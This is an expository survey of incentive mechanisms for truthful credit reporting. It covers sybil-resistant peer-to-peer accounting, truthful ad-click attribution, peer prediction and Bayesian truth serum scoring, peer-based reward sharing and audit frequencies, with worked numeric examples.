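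A more practical loophole is a false report by a partner. In *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms in P2P Networks*, a master's thesis at Delft, Stannat (2020) points out that Drop-Edge prevents an agent from gaining by its own false report but not by someone else's. If $k$ is a candidate and $j$ isn't, $i$ believes $j$, so $j$ can report work that $k$ never did. Two agents can take turns doing this for each other.

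Stannat prefers a ledger in which both parties sign each record. In TrustChain, a system built at Delft, every agent keeps its records in a chain, and each record contains a code computed from the previous record. If $k$ deletes or alters an old record, the codes no longer match. If $k$ deletes only the latest record, to hide a debt, $j$ still has a copy that $k$ signed. The opposed interests of helper and beneficiary caused the trouble in BarterCast, but here they protect the ledger, because one of the two always wants to keep the record and so at least one copy survives.

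A beneficiary might still take the help and refuse to sign. A signature proves only that two parties agreed, so two colluding agents can sign for work that never happened. A single agent with two identities can do the same by signing for both.

### Agents that do not exist

In 2010, Seuken and colleagues regarded sybils as a lesser danger. File-sharing networks had a long history of altered programs that lied about uploads, but researchers had not yet seen a sybil attack on these networks in practice. In theory, however, ledgers are unusually exposed to sybils, because a sybil with a good score can ask for help and pass it on to its owner, whose own score doesn't suffer. Fake web pages that link to a real one, by contrast, are useful to their creator only for raising the real page's position in search results.

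Suppose $j$ has done 10 units of work for $i$ and received 10 in return. It creates three sybils and reports that each of them did 10 units for $j$. When the sybils ask $i$ for help, $j$ isn't a candidate, so $i$ counts $j$'s reports under Drop-Edge. Each sybil has a route of 10 units through $j$ to $i$ and scores 10. When they have used up their scores, $j$ can create three more.

Drop-Edge, the rule that removed the reason to lie, makes this easier. Agent $j$ reports that it owes its sybils 30 units, but Drop-Edge ignores $j$'s reports whenever $j$ is a candidate. The debt therefore never counts against $j$, and $j$ can vouch for as many sybils as it likes.

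Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, argued that no reasonable ledger can escape. They assume that a scoring rule has four properties:

1. Adding an agent with no dealings changes nobody else's score.
2. Scores don't depend on agents' names.
3. In at least one situation, a single favorable report from an agent that $i$ has dealt with raises a stranger's score above the default.
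4. No candidate can gain by misreporting.

Suppose that, in the situation of the third property, a real stranger $k$ works for $j$, $j$ reports the work, and $i$ then helps $k$. Now suppose $j$ creates a sybil, which changes no scores by the first property. Agent $i$ knows as little about the sybil as it knew about $k$, so by the second property the same report about the sybil would raise its score just as much. By the fourth property, $j$ loses nothing by making that report. The sybil, which has done no work, therefore gets the help that $k$ would have got.

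This proof seems sound within its scope, because $i$ has only reports and can't tell a real stranger from an invented one. The dispute is over how much $j$ gains. Seuken and Parkes call an attack *strongly beneficial* if the help gained per unit of work done grows without limit as $j$ repeats it, and *weakly beneficial* if this ratio stays bounded. They classed the attack in the proof as strongly beneficial, on the ground that it involves no work.

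Stannat objects that $j$ first had to do real work for $i$, or $i$ wouldn't have believed $j$. Once that work is counted, one sybil with a limited score is only a weakly beneficial attack. To restore the theorem, he adds the assumption that vouching for a second sybil doesn't lower the first one's score. The number of sybils can then grow without limit without $j$ doing any more work. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) gives the correction and conditions under which a ledger resists strong attacks.

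Drop-Edge is still open to a strong attack after the correction. By 2014, Seuken and Parkes were already counting the attacker's work and had replaced the third property with *strong transitive trust*, which means that once $j$ has done enough for $i$, $i$ will help any number of strangers who have worked for $j$. They proved that every ledger with this property and the other three, including Drop-Edge, permits a strong attack.

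### Limiting what a sybil can gain

One remedy is Seuken and Parkes's variant of Drop-Edge, in which $i$ keeps a separate count of its trust in $j$. The count goes up by 1 for each unit of work that $j$ does for $i$ and down by 1 for each unit that $i$ does for someone else on $j$'s recommendation. When it reaches zero, $j$'s recommendations no longer have any effect. This rules out strong attacks, but $j$ can still make a limited gain, because it can use up its trust by recommending sybils and still use its own score. The limit also hurts honest strangers, because if $j$ has already vouched for many of them, the next one gets nothing.

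The designer could also lower $j$'s own score for every unit that $i$ gives to an agent $j$ vouched for. Sybils then bring no gain, but $j$ can lose score by admitting that a real agent helped it, so it would do better to keep quiet. Seuken and Parkes proved that this conflict is unavoidable under the first two properties. A ledger can combine any two of honest reporting, some trust in strangers on another agent's word, and full protection against sybils, but not all three. For instance, giving every agent the same score achieves honesty and protection, but is useless for the same reason as an equal split.

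Another remedy, suggested in the 2011 paper, is to recalculate each candidate's score with every possible set of up to $K$ agents removed and use the lowest result. If $j$ has at most $K$ sybils, one of the recalculations removes them all. This makes sense where extra identities cost something. A person might have one internet address at home and another at work but would have to pay for a third, so $K = 2$ could be enough. However, a real stranger now needs several independent witnesses, and if agents meet at random, the chance of having $K$ witnesses falls exponentially as $K$ rises.

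Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, also aim to limit the gain from sybils instead of preventing it. Members give one another feedback, and the system scores them using random walks through the network. Each walk starts from a trusted member and moves at every step to someone to whom the current member has given feedback, with more feedback making the move more likely. Members reached more often get higher scores. Each step has a fixed chance of ending the walk, so a long string of sybils gains little. The system also cuts the score of anyone whom nearly all walks reach through the same intermediary, since sybils typically depend on one real account.

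In simulated attacks on forum records from MakerDAO, an online organization that issues a digital currency, both measures limited what 50 sybils could gain, and they worked better together. The records covered 2,057 users over about three years. A third measure, which made old feedback count for less, backfired because an attacker can create new identities every week and benefit from the weight given to recent feedback. Reducing credit that depends on one intermediary probably also hurts honest newcomers, who may know only the member who invited them.

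*Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks* (2023) builds on MeritRank and recalculates scores periodically, so that sybils must keep making real contributions to maintain good scores. This is a modest success, since it does not eliminate the sybils.

Money avoids the problem more cleanly, because a sybil's owner has to spend real money for the sybil to buy help. *Credit networks*, in which people promise to pay for what their friends consume, are safe for the same reason, since anyone who vouches for a sybil has to pay its bills. But credit networks require friends who already trust one another, and paying with money requires some way to tie the payment to the help. Otherwise, whoever acts first must trust the other to follow through.

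### Why last-click credit rewards late reports

Online advertisers deal with fewer agents and know who they are. A user may click on ads from several platforms before buying, and the advertiser wants to divide the credit among them. Most advertisers give all of it to the platform with the last click. That click may not have caused the sale, but An, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Last-Click*, accept the convention and study how to determine which click was last.

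Click times used to be easy to check because each click sent the user through an independent measuring company, which recorded the time and passed the user on to the shop. The industry has moved away from these redirects to make pages load faster and protect privacy. When the sale happens in an app store or on a large shopping site, the advertiser sees the time of the sale but depends on the platforms for the click times.

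Suppose a user clicks on platform A's ad at 10:40 and on B's at 10:50, then buys at 11:00. B deserves the credit. If A waits 15 minutes before reporting its click, the report arrives at 10:55 and A gets the credit instead. But A doesn't know when the user will buy, and if it waited 25 minutes, the report would arrive at 11:05, too late to earn anything. Each platform therefore weighs the chance of reporting after its rival against the chance of missing the sale.

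An and colleagues worked out how much damage this does when two platforms have the same pattern of click times. Suppose both use the same delay, and let $p$ be the probability that a delayed report still arrives before the sale. A platform wins if only its own report arrives in time, and half the time if both do. Its expected credit is

$$p(1-p) + \frac{p^2}{2}.$$

A platform that reported at once would win at least whenever its rival missed the sale, which has probability $1-p$. The delay can be an equilibrium only if a platform that waits wins at least that often, which requires $p \geq 2 - \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.586. If both reports arrive in time, they arrive in the correct order because the delays are equal. If only one arrives, the missing report belongs to the later click, so the wrong platform wins. The advertiser therefore credits the right platform with probability $p^2$, which can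 be as low as 0.343. If the platforms' click times follow different patterns, the accuracy can be arbitrarily close to zero.

### The Peer-Validated Mechanism

A rule is dominant-strategy truthful here only if a later report never earns a platform more credit. But a later click is evidence that the platform was last, so an accurate rule shouldn't reduce credit for a later report either. The best compromise is to ignore the time in a platform's own report and base its credit on the other platforms' reports.

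The *Peer-Validated Mechanism* uses past statistics to do this. The advertiser estimates the probability $\beta_i$ that platform $i$ has the last click. It then finds a cutoff time such that all the other platforms' clicks come before the cutoff with probability $\beta_i$. If other platforms have reported, platform $i$ gets full credit when all their reports fall before its cutoff, and nothing otherwise. If no other platform has reported, platform $i$ gets $\beta_i$ of the credit. Reports that arrive after the sale never count.

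With two similar platforms, each is equally likely to be last, so $\beta_i$ is 1/2 and the cutoff is the median click time. Each platform gets credit if the other's click came before the median. If click times are independent, four cases are equally likely:

| A's click | B's click | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the median | Before the median | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Before the median | After the median | 0 | 1 | 1 |
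| After the median | Before the median | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After the median | After the median | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The platform with the true last click gets credit in all but the last case, so the accuracy is 0.75. This figure doesn't include the undeserved credit that the other platform gets when both clicks are early. On average, the advertiser gives 1 unit of credit per sale, 0.75 to the right platform and 0.25 to the wrong one. Each platform's average credit equals its true chance of having the last click.

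An and colleagues proved that no dominant-strategy truthful rule is more accurate when the platforms are alike. The missing quarter is lost because the rule must be truthful, and this loss grows with the number of platforms.

| Number of similar platforms | Accuracy of the Peer-Validated Mechanism | Worst-case accuracy of last-click credit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.343 |
| 3 | 0.615 | at most 0.334 |
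| 4 | 0.528 | at most 0.231 |
| 5 | 0.465 | at most 0.161 |

Last-click credit may do better in practice than its worst case suggests. In simulations with click times modeled on the logs of four real platforms, the new rule was on average 0.04 more accurate than last-click credit for two similar platforms, 0.07 for pairs of different platforms, and 0.30 for five similar platforms. An advertiser that uses only two similar platforms would gain little accuracy from the new rule and might reasonably keep the simpler one.

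Platforms can still hurt each other. Suppose the median click comes 15 minutes before the sale, at 10:45. If A's click is at 10:40 and B's is at 10:50, B correctly gets the credit. If A delays its report until 10:50, A still gets nothing, but B loses its credit because A's reported click is now after the median. A might think this worthwhile if it competes with B for next year's budget. An and colleagues leave such long-running rivalry for future work. They also assume that every platform really had a click. A platform that invented one could collect credit based on its rivals' reports.

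### Information, budgets and prior knowledge

Both rules discard information to keep reports honest. Drop-Edge loses very little in a large network because few agents compete at any moment, and the rest can judge them without a stake in the result. The advertiser has no such neutral parties, since every platform that reports on clicks also competes for the credit. The rule also has to ignore a platform's own timestamp when computing that platform's credit, though the timestamp would be the best evidence about its click if it were reliable.

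This also explains why the advertiser's budget doesn't balance on each sale. With two platforms, A and B, each one's credit may depend only on the other's report. If the two credits had to add up to 1 whatever the reports, they would have to be fixed shares. Splitting the credit when both platforms qualify wouldn't work, because if both clicks were early and each platform got half, A could delay its report past the median to take away B's credit and collect the whole unit.

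Balance on average may be good enough for an advertiser, since over 1,000 independent sales the total credit for two similar platforms would usually be within about 45 units of 1,000. It works poorly for a single project with a reward of 12, because the designer might have to pay 24 or nothing. Drop-Edge doesn't have this problem, because $i$ always gives exactly one unit of help to someone. Even if $i$ divided a fixed sum among the candidates in proportion to their positive scores, none of them could gain by misreporting, since the scores don't depend on any candidate's reports.

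Drop-Edge needs no statistics about typical behavior, but it needs many agents with overlapping histories and a common unit of work. The Peer-Validated Mechanism works with only two agents, provided that the advertiser knows how their click times are distributed. If the advertiser's estimates are wrong, a platform still can't raise its credit for the current sale by reporting late, but the cutoffs, average shares and budget will be wrong too. The advertiser would naturally base those estimates on the platforms' past reports, so a platform may report late now to get a higher $\beta_i$ in the future. Its own reports would then affect its credit. An and colleagues list this among the problems they haven't solved.

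## Paying for reports by comparing them: peer prediction

A rule that ignores an agent's own report removes a reason to lie, but it gives the agent no reason to be honest or to look closely at what the others did. A designer can create that reason by paying for accurate reports, which is simple if there is a record of the work to check them against. When there is no such record, *peer prediction* sets the payment by comparing an agent's report with what other agents report.

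Simply paying witnesses for agreement doesn't work. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows this with an example about product reviews. Before trying a product of unknown quality, buyers expect a good experience with probability 0.65. A buyer who then has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one with probability 0.54. If buyers are paid only for agreeing, this buyer will report a good experience. Similarly, a witness who saw B do poor work would report good work if B usually does well.

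### Scoring a forecast

The remedy uses a tool for paying forecasters. Suppose a forecaster states a probability $q$ of rain, and let $x$ be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster earns

$$1 - (x - q)^2.$$

If the forecaster's real belief is $p$, the expected score is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-q^2] = 1 - p(1-p) - (p-q)^2.$$

The term $p(1-p)$ reflects the forecaster's uncertainty and does not depend on $q$. The last term is the penalty for misstating one's belief, and it is zero only when $q = p$. A *scoring rule* like this one, where only an honest forecast maximizes the expected score, is called *strictly proper*.

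Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the forecaster earned $q$ when it rained and $1-q$ when it didn't, someone who thought the chance of rain was 60% would earn the most on average by announcing 100%.

Another proper rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is simple, but the penalty can be arbitrarily large when something happens that the forecaster had called nearly impossible. A proper rule stays proper if the designer multiplies every payment by the same positive number or adds a constant, so the designer can adjust the stakes and the average payment separately.

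### A peer's report in place of the truth

When the designer will never learn the truth, Miller and colleagues use another agent's report as the event to forecast:

1. Each witness reports only what it saw, for example "good" or "poor".
2. The designer works out what a witness who saw that would expect a particular peer to report.
3. The designer scores this forecast against the peer's actual report.

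Suppose A and C both watched B work. A witness who saw good work expects a peer to report "good" with probability 0.8, and a witness who saw poor work expects it with probability 0.3. The designer knows these figures. C then earns the following:

| C's report | A reports "good" | A reports "poor" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" (a forecast of 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| "Poor" (a forecast of 0.3) | 0.51 | 0.91 |

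If A is honest and C saw good work, C earns an average of $0.8 \times 0.96 + 0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.84$ by telling the truth and 0.59 by lying. If A is honest and C saw poor work, C earns an average of 0.79 by telling the truth and 0.54 by lying. In both cases honesty earns C 0.25 more, which is the square of the difference between the two forecasts. C doesn't have to calculate any of this if it trusts the designer to do so.

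So A and C each do best by being honest if the other is. Miller and colleagues proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium whenever different observations lead to different forecasts of the peer's report. They call this condition *stochastic relevance* and show that, when agents observe the same thing with independent errors, it fails only by coincidence.

### What honesty costs

A margin of 0.25 won't deter C from lying if the lie gains C 2 units of credit. The designer has to multiply the scores by more than 8 so that a lie loses more in score than it gains in credit. At a scale of 8, an honest witness earns about 6.6 on average. Subtracting the same amount from every payment, so that the lowest is zero, reduces this to about 3.7. But if A, B and C each report on the other two, the six reports cost about 22 in total, which is more than the whole reward of 12.

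Combining the method with an impartial rule allows much smaller payments. C's report about B then can't affect C's own credit, so the score doesn't have to outweigh any gain in credit from misreporting, and in theory even the smallest payment is enough.

The payment still has to be large enough to make looking worth the effort. In this example, an agent who hasn't looked at B's work believes there is a 0.6 probability that it was good. Always answering "good" without looking earns 0.72 on average, while looking and reporting honestly earns 0.82. Looking therefore adds 0.10, so if it costs 1 unit, the payments must be multiplied by more than 10.

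The designer can avoid paying from outside the group if at least three agents report on the same work. Suppose a fourth helper, D, also watched B. The designer scores A against C, C against D, and D against A. A pays C's score, C pays D's, and D pays A's. The payments cancel out, and no agent can influence the score it pays for. Honest and equally well-informed witnesses expect to break even, but some will lose by bad luck and may refuse to pay, so Miller and colleagues suggest collecting a deposit beforehand. A witness that knows it saw less than the others should expect to lose and might decline to take part.

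If agents report one after another and the designer scores each report against the next, the last agent has nobody to be scored against and so no reason to be honest. The agent before then has no reliable peer, and the problem can spread back through all the earlier agents. The designer can prevent this by keeping the last three reports secret until all are in, then scoring those three against one another in a ring.

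### When the premises fail

The example assumes that C shares the designer's beliefs about what A will say, but honesty is still best for C if their beliefs differ slightly. C's expected score falls with the distance between C's real belief and the forecast that the designer attributes to C, so C chooses the report whose forecast is closer. Honesty is best as long as C's belief is above 0.55, the midpoint between 0.3 and 0.8, after seeing good work and below it after seeing poor work.

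Larger differences are harmful. If C saw poor work but knows that A is B's friend and will say "good" with probability 0.9, C earns 0.55 by telling the truth and 0.90 by lying. Miller and colleagues discuss the similar problem of the "yes man", who knows something about the boss's opinion and reports that instead of his own. They suggest asking agents for any special knowledge along with their reports, or not telling them which peer they will be compared with.

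A few liars don't destroy the incentive, and the same midpoint shows how much lying would. If A sometimes calls poor work good, C's belief after seeing poor work rises above 0.3, but it stays below 0.55 unless A does this more than about 36% of the time.

Weakly related observations are a more serious problem because the margin is the square of the difference between the forecasts. If good and poor work led to forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5, the margin would be only 0.01. The scale would then have to be more than 200 to outweigh a lie worth 2, and C's payment would depend mostly on luck.

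Bribing a single witness is less of a threat. If B gains 2 from C's lie, B can offer C at most 2, and the scale of just over 8 already makes the lie cost C more than that. But B could also approach A. If A and C both agree to call B's poor work good, each earns 0.96 instead of the 0.79 they would expect from honesty, so they would gain from the lie even without a bribe.

Even when all these premises hold, witnesses who overlooked the same part of B's work will still earn high scores.

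### The Bayesian truth serum

The designer in the example had to know the figures 0.8 and 0.3. A website with thousands of old reviews can estimate such numbers, but a designer with a new team usually can't. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) introduced a method that doesn't need them. Each agent gives its own answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the group predicted.

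Let $\bar{x}_k$ be the share of agents who give answer $k$, and $\bar{y}_k$ the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. An agent who answers $a$ and predicts shares $y_k$ scores

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_a}{\bar{y}_a} + \sum_k \bar{x}_k \ln\frac{y_k}{\bar{x}_k}.$$

The first part rewards surprisingly common answers. An answer that half the group gives scores 0.69 if the average prediction was 25%, and −0.41 if it was 75%. The second part penalizes inaccurate predictions and is zero for a perfect prediction.

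Honesty pays because people treat their own observation as evidence of what others saw. Suppose that four jobs in seven are sound and the rest are flawed. Of the agents who look at a sound job, 90% see good work, while only 20% do so if the job is flawed. These figures produce the forecasts of 0.8 and 0.3 used above. In a very large group of honest agents, the first part of the score is then:

| The job | Share who say "good" | Average prediction for "good" | Score for "good" | Score for "poor" |
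|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 73% | 0.22 | −0.82 |
| Flawed | 20% | 36% | −0.60 | 0.38 |

When the job is sound, the few agents who saw poor work predict too low a share for "good". This pulls the average prediction down, so "good" is more common than predicted. An agent who saw good work thinks the job is sound with probability 6/7, so it expects 0.10 from telling the truth and −0.65 from lying. For an agent who saw poor work, the figures are 0.21 and −0.48. Prelec's result also covers people who believe they are in the minority. They would have to hide their opinion if the designer paid for agreement.

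The designer doesn't have to know the agents' beliefs, but the agents must start from the same ones. The group also has to be large, which is a serious restriction for a team. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three agents, each of whom sees a high or low signal. An agent that sees a high signal expects a score of −0.450 if it reports the signal truthfully and 0.298 if it lies.

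The failure comes from counting so few answers. In this example, the agent compares the answers with predictions that exclude its own, which leaves only one other agent's answer in each comparison. A small correction, needed to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, makes the measured share of "high" either one third or two thirds. A peer that also saw a high signal predicts 76%, so "high" looks surprisingly rare even when the peer reports it. The group size needed depends on the agents' beliefs, so a designer can't tell whether a team is large enough.

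### A version for small groups

The robust version that Witkowski and Parkes propose works with three or more agents when there are only two possible answers. It returns to the quadratic score and constructs the forecast from somebody else's prediction. Suppose A, C and D are reporting on B. To pay C, the designer does the following:

1. Take A's prediction of the share who will say "good", and call it $y$.
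2. Let $\delta$ be the distance from $y$ to 0 or 1, whichever is closer.
3. Raise the prediction to $y + \delta$ if C says "good", or lower it to $y - \delta$ if C says "poor".
4. Score this adjusted forecast against D's answer, and pay C.
5. Score C's own prediction against D's answer, and pay C for that too.

If A saw good work, A predicts 0.8, and C's answer raises this to 1 or lowers it to 0.6. If A saw poor work, A predicts 0.3, and C's answer raises this to 0.6 or lowers it to 0. Suppose C saw good work. If C also knew what A saw, C would expect D to say "good" with probability 0.875 when A saw good work and 0.5 when A saw poor work. In each case C's belief is higher than A's prediction, so it is closer to the raised forecast than to the lowered one. C therefore wants the designer to raise the forecast, whatever A saw, and can make that happen by telling the truth. The same reasoning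 works in reverse if C saw poor work.

In the example, after good work, C earns 0.848 for the adjusted forecast by telling the truth and 0.752 by lying. After poor work, C earns 0.772 for the truth and 0.628 for a lie. The smaller margin, 0.096, is well below the 0.25 that a designer who knew everyone's beliefs could achieve. Not knowing those beliefs raises the scale needed to outweigh a lie worth 2 from 8 to roughly 21.

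Payments are never negative, so nobody can lose by taking part, but the designer has to fund them. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* extends the approach to more than two answers. Dropping the assumption of shared beliefs is harder, but Witkowski and Parkes describe another version of their mechanism that does so for two possible answers. It asks agents what they expect both before and after they make their observations, so a designer would have to question the helpers before the work began.

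### Dividing a reward and paying for honesty at once

These methods produce reports, and the designer still needs a rule to turn them into credit. The simplest one in Carvalho (2010), *Sharing Rewards Based on Subjective Opinions*, divides the reward in proportion to the grades that agents receive from one another. No agent can gain by misreporting alone, but friends can inflate each other's grades. Carvalho and Larson (2011), in *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards*, therefore added a payment for honesty. Agent $i$'s credit is

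$$g_i + \alpha h_i.$$

Here $g_i$ is what the students' pie method would give agent $i$ if each agent sliced its pie in proportion to the grades it gave. The honesty score $h_i$ is the average of $i$'s truth-serum scores, and the designer chooses the weight $\alpha$.

Their example has six agents, a reward of 1,000 and a weight of 100. Agent F earns 191.80 from its grades and C earns 170.30. After the honesty scores are applied, F has 170.80 and C has 179.30. C overtakes F because of what each said about the other agents. A designer might reasonably dislike this if they want credit to track contribution.

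In theory, the truth-serum scores cancel out, so the credits add up to the reward. But the rule needs a small correction to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and with this correction the scores no longer cancel exactly. In simulations, the credits added up to more than the reward when there were no more agents than possible grades. Carvalho and Larson suggest using no more than $\sqrt{n-2}$ grades for $n$ agents. A team of six could then use only two grades, and a ten-point scale would need a team of at least 102.

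A year later, Carvalho and Larson (2012) proposed a rule for small groups that doesn't ask for predictions. *Sharing Rewards Among Strangers Based on Peer Evaluations* assumes at least four agents who have never met and who initially regard every grade from 1 to $M$ as equally likely for each peer. An agent who then sees work worth a 7 thinks another witness is twice as likely to give a 7 as any other grade. The designer can calculate this forecast without past data and score it against the grade from a randomly chosen peer. The designer then subtracts the average score of others whom the agent can't influence. The adjusted scores add up to zero, so the budget balances exactly.

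With ten grades, the score before this subtraction is 0.256 if the two grades match and 0.074 if they don't. The rule now rewards agreement, which is what Miller and colleagues warned against. This is safe here only because strangers have no popular grade to report in place of their honest one. Among colleagues who know that nearly everyone gets an 8, a witness who saw work worth a 3 would score higher by reporting an 8.

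Carvalho and Larson also write that honesty is best whatever the others report. Their proof doesn't support this, because they calculate an agent's expected score as if the peer were honest. If the peer gives everyone a 10, the agent scores best by doing the same.

Luck plays a large part in small groups. In their main example, four agents share 100 units with a weight of 50, and all of them tell the truth:

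| Agent | From grades | After honesty scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 26.86 | 23.81 |
| B | 11.27 | 8.22 |
| C | 36.38 | 39.43 |
| D | 25.49 | 28.54 |

B, C and D each matched a peer's grade once, and A never did. B still lost because the scores the designer subtracted from B's happened to be higher. C and D gained, so D overtook A. Comparing each grade with several peers reduces the effect of luck. A different scoring rule can also give partial credit for a near miss, so that saying 9 when the peer says 10 earns more than saying 1.

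The weight involves a harder compromise. Carvalho and Larson proved that credit is never negative if

$$\alpha \leq \frac{V}{2n},$$

where $V$ is the reward, and that no two agents can expect to gain by agreeing to inflate each other's grades if

$$\alpha \geq \frac{V(M+1)^3}{2n}.$$

In the example the limits are 12.5 and about 16,600. Both are worst-case figures, and simulations with 100 agents were less discouraging. A colluding pair gained slightly on average at a weight of 10, broke even at 25 and lost at 50. But at 50, about six of the 100 agents had negative credit even when every agent was honest.

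This kind of payment can't correct a prejudice the witnesses share. Carvalho and Larson cite a study of student teams in which gender and race seemed to influence the ratings, and they present honesty scores as a remedy for such problems. But if A and C both underrate B for the same reason, each one's report predicts the other's well, and both earn high scores.

### Equilibria without information

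Honesty isn't the only equilibrium. In the first example, if A always says "good", C's best reply is to say "good" as well, whatever it saw. Both agents always saying "poor" is also an equilibrium.

| What A and C do | Average score for each |
|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.82 |
| Always say "good" | 0.96 |
| Always say "poor" | 0.91 |

Honest reporting earns agents the least of the three, and it is the only one that requires anyone to look at the work. The robust truth serum has the same weakness. In the example, agents earn about 1.64 each if they are honest, but the maximum of 2 if they all say "good" and predict that everyone else will.

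Miller and colleagues point out that when the payments balance, the whole group can't increase its total payment by colluding. But agents can still save the effort of looking by agreeing on an answer in advance.

Later designs make empty answers pay less by comparing reports across several tasks. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposes paying two agents for agreeing about the same task and subtracting how often their answers agree on different tasks. In the example, two honest witnesses agree about the same piece of work 76% of the time. They agree on unrelated pieces 52% of the time, because "good" is the more common answer, so each earns 0.24 on average. If both always say "good", they agree every time in both comparisons and earn 0.

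To see that no other strategy does better, suppose A says "good" with probability $a$ after seeing good work and $b$ after seeing poor work, and let $a'$ and $b'$ be the same for C. The average score is then

$$0.24\,(a-b)(a'-b').$$

An agent that ignores what it sees has $a = b$, so its score is zero. The highest possible score is 0.24. Agents reach it if they both report honestly or if they both swap the words "good" and "poor", though they have no obvious reason to prefer swapping.

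Paying only for exact matches works less well with more than two grades, because neighboring grades tend to occur together. A witness who saw work worth a 4 may expect the peer to report a 5. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) propose paying for every combination of grades that occurs more often on the same task than on different ones. Honest reporting then earns at least as much as any other joint strategy, and strictly more than any in which the agents ignore what they saw. The designer has to know which combinations occur together, or learn this from many reports.

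The mechanism in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2020) needs neither. The designer divides the tasks into two batches and, for each batch, makes a table of how often each pair of answers occurred. The payment is the product of the two tables' determinants. With two possible answers, a determinant is the count of matching "good" answers times the count of matching "poor" answers, minus the product of the two mismatch counts. Garbling an agent's answers multiplies both determinants, on average, by the same number between −1 and 1, so it cannot raise the expected payment. Honesty is therefore best whatever strategy the peers use, provided the tasks are alike and each agent treats them all the same way. Four tasks are enough when there are two possible answers.

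These designs suit agents who judge many similar pieces of work, such as reviewers of short programs, but they don't help with a single project that three people finished together.

They can also fail if witnesses can see who did each task. Suppose half the pieces are by B and half by D, and A and C agree to call everything by B good and everything by D poor. Their reports always match on the same piece and match on different pieces half the time, so under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule each earns 0.5, more than twice what honest witnesses earn. Hiding the names would prevent this, but teammates can often tell whose work it is.

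### Why self-reports are hard to score

The same method fails when B reports work that only B knows about, such as an evening of testing alone. A's report will be the same whether or not B did the testing, so the two forecasts are equal and the margin is zero however the score is scaled.

If A did see something, the method can work in principle, but lying is more tempting because a false claim about oneself directly raises one's own credit. With forecasts of 0.8 and 0.3, deterring a false claim that raised B's credit from 4 to 8 would require a scale of more than 16. Since A saw something, the designer could simply ask A, who gains less by lying. Carvalho and Larson exclude self-assessments from both of their rules for fear of bias.

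A designer can easily lose the necessary link. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (June 2026) had language-model agents design incentives for honest grading at universities. One proposal scored each grade against a figure that the agents had calculated without that grader's data. This sensibly prevented graders from influencing the standard used to judge them, but the figure was also statistically independent of what the grader had observed, so the score couldn't reward honesty.

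Under the quadratic score, if a grader's observation gives no information about the comparison figure, the best forecast is always that figure's average. Honest grades vary with the students' work, and each departure from the average lowers the grader's expected score. In a small test case, a grader who always gave the same grade scored −1.130 and an honest one scored −1.348. A reviewing agent in the same project noticed the flaw and rejected the proposal. A score for honesty needs a comparison that the reporter can't influence but that depends on the same facts the reporter saw.

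### Tests with people

The largest field test concerns a decision much like awarding credit. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) asked 1,345 owners of very small businesses in India to rank their neighbors' businesses. They also gave cash grants to randomly chosen owners, so they could check the rankings against what people did with the money. On average, a grant raised monthly profits by about 9.4% of the grant's value. The estimate was between 24% and 30% for owners ranked in the top third by their neighbors, who evidently had information that a lender would have found hard to discover.

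The owners' rankings became less accurate when they heard that the rankings would affect who received a grant. Payments based on the robust truth serum made the rankings more accurate again, and so did having people report in front of their neighbors. Rigol and Roth examine the payment rule in a separate paper, *Paying for the Truth*. Public reporting is simpler because nobody needs to understand a scoring rule, but it relies on neighbors who know the facts and whose opinion matters to the speaker.

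Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) found the opposite effect of payments in *Trick or Treat*. Online workers played a repeated game in which each player received private information and was asked to report it. Under peer prediction payments, many players learned to coordinate on answers that carried no information, even in versions designed to make some of those answers unattractive. Without such payments, most players consistently told the truth.

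The two experiments are compatible. The Indian owners already had a reason to lie, and paying them for honesty counteracted it. The online workers had no such reason until the payment gave them one, and repeated rounds let them discover which answers paid. A designer who already uses an impartial rule is closer to the second situation, and might do better not to pay honest witnesses for honesty unless finding out the facts takes real effort.

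## Auditing claims and penalising false ones

Comparing reports is useful when nobody can establish the facts. Often somebody can, by reading a project's records or questioning the people who worked on it. An *audit* is a check of a claim by someone other than the claimant that takes time or other resources and carries a penalty if the claim is false. If audits took no resources, the designer would check everything and wouldn't need the claims. Since they do, the designer wants to check as little as possible while still leaving helpers no reason to lie.

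### How often to check

Suppose a lie gains $g$ if nobody catches it. With probability $p$ the designer catches it, takes back the $g$ and imposes a penalty $F$. The liar expects to gain

$$(1-p)\,g - pF,$$

so honesty pays when this is zero or less, which means

$$p \geq \frac{g}{g+F}.$$

In the running example, the designer divides 12 units in proportion to the claims, and B raises its credit from 4 to 7.2 by claiming 12. The lie gains 3.2. The designer must catch it at least 44% of the time if the penalty is 4, but only 21% of the time if the penalty is 12. Larger lies call for more checking:

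| B's claim | Gain if missed | Least $p$ with $F = 4$ | Least $p$ with $F = 12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.2 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 392 | 7.76 | 0.66 | 0.39 |

A designer who prefers to check all claims at the same rate can make the penalty grow with the size of the lie. If the penalty is always three times what the agent gains by lying, catching a quarter of lies is enough to deter all of them.

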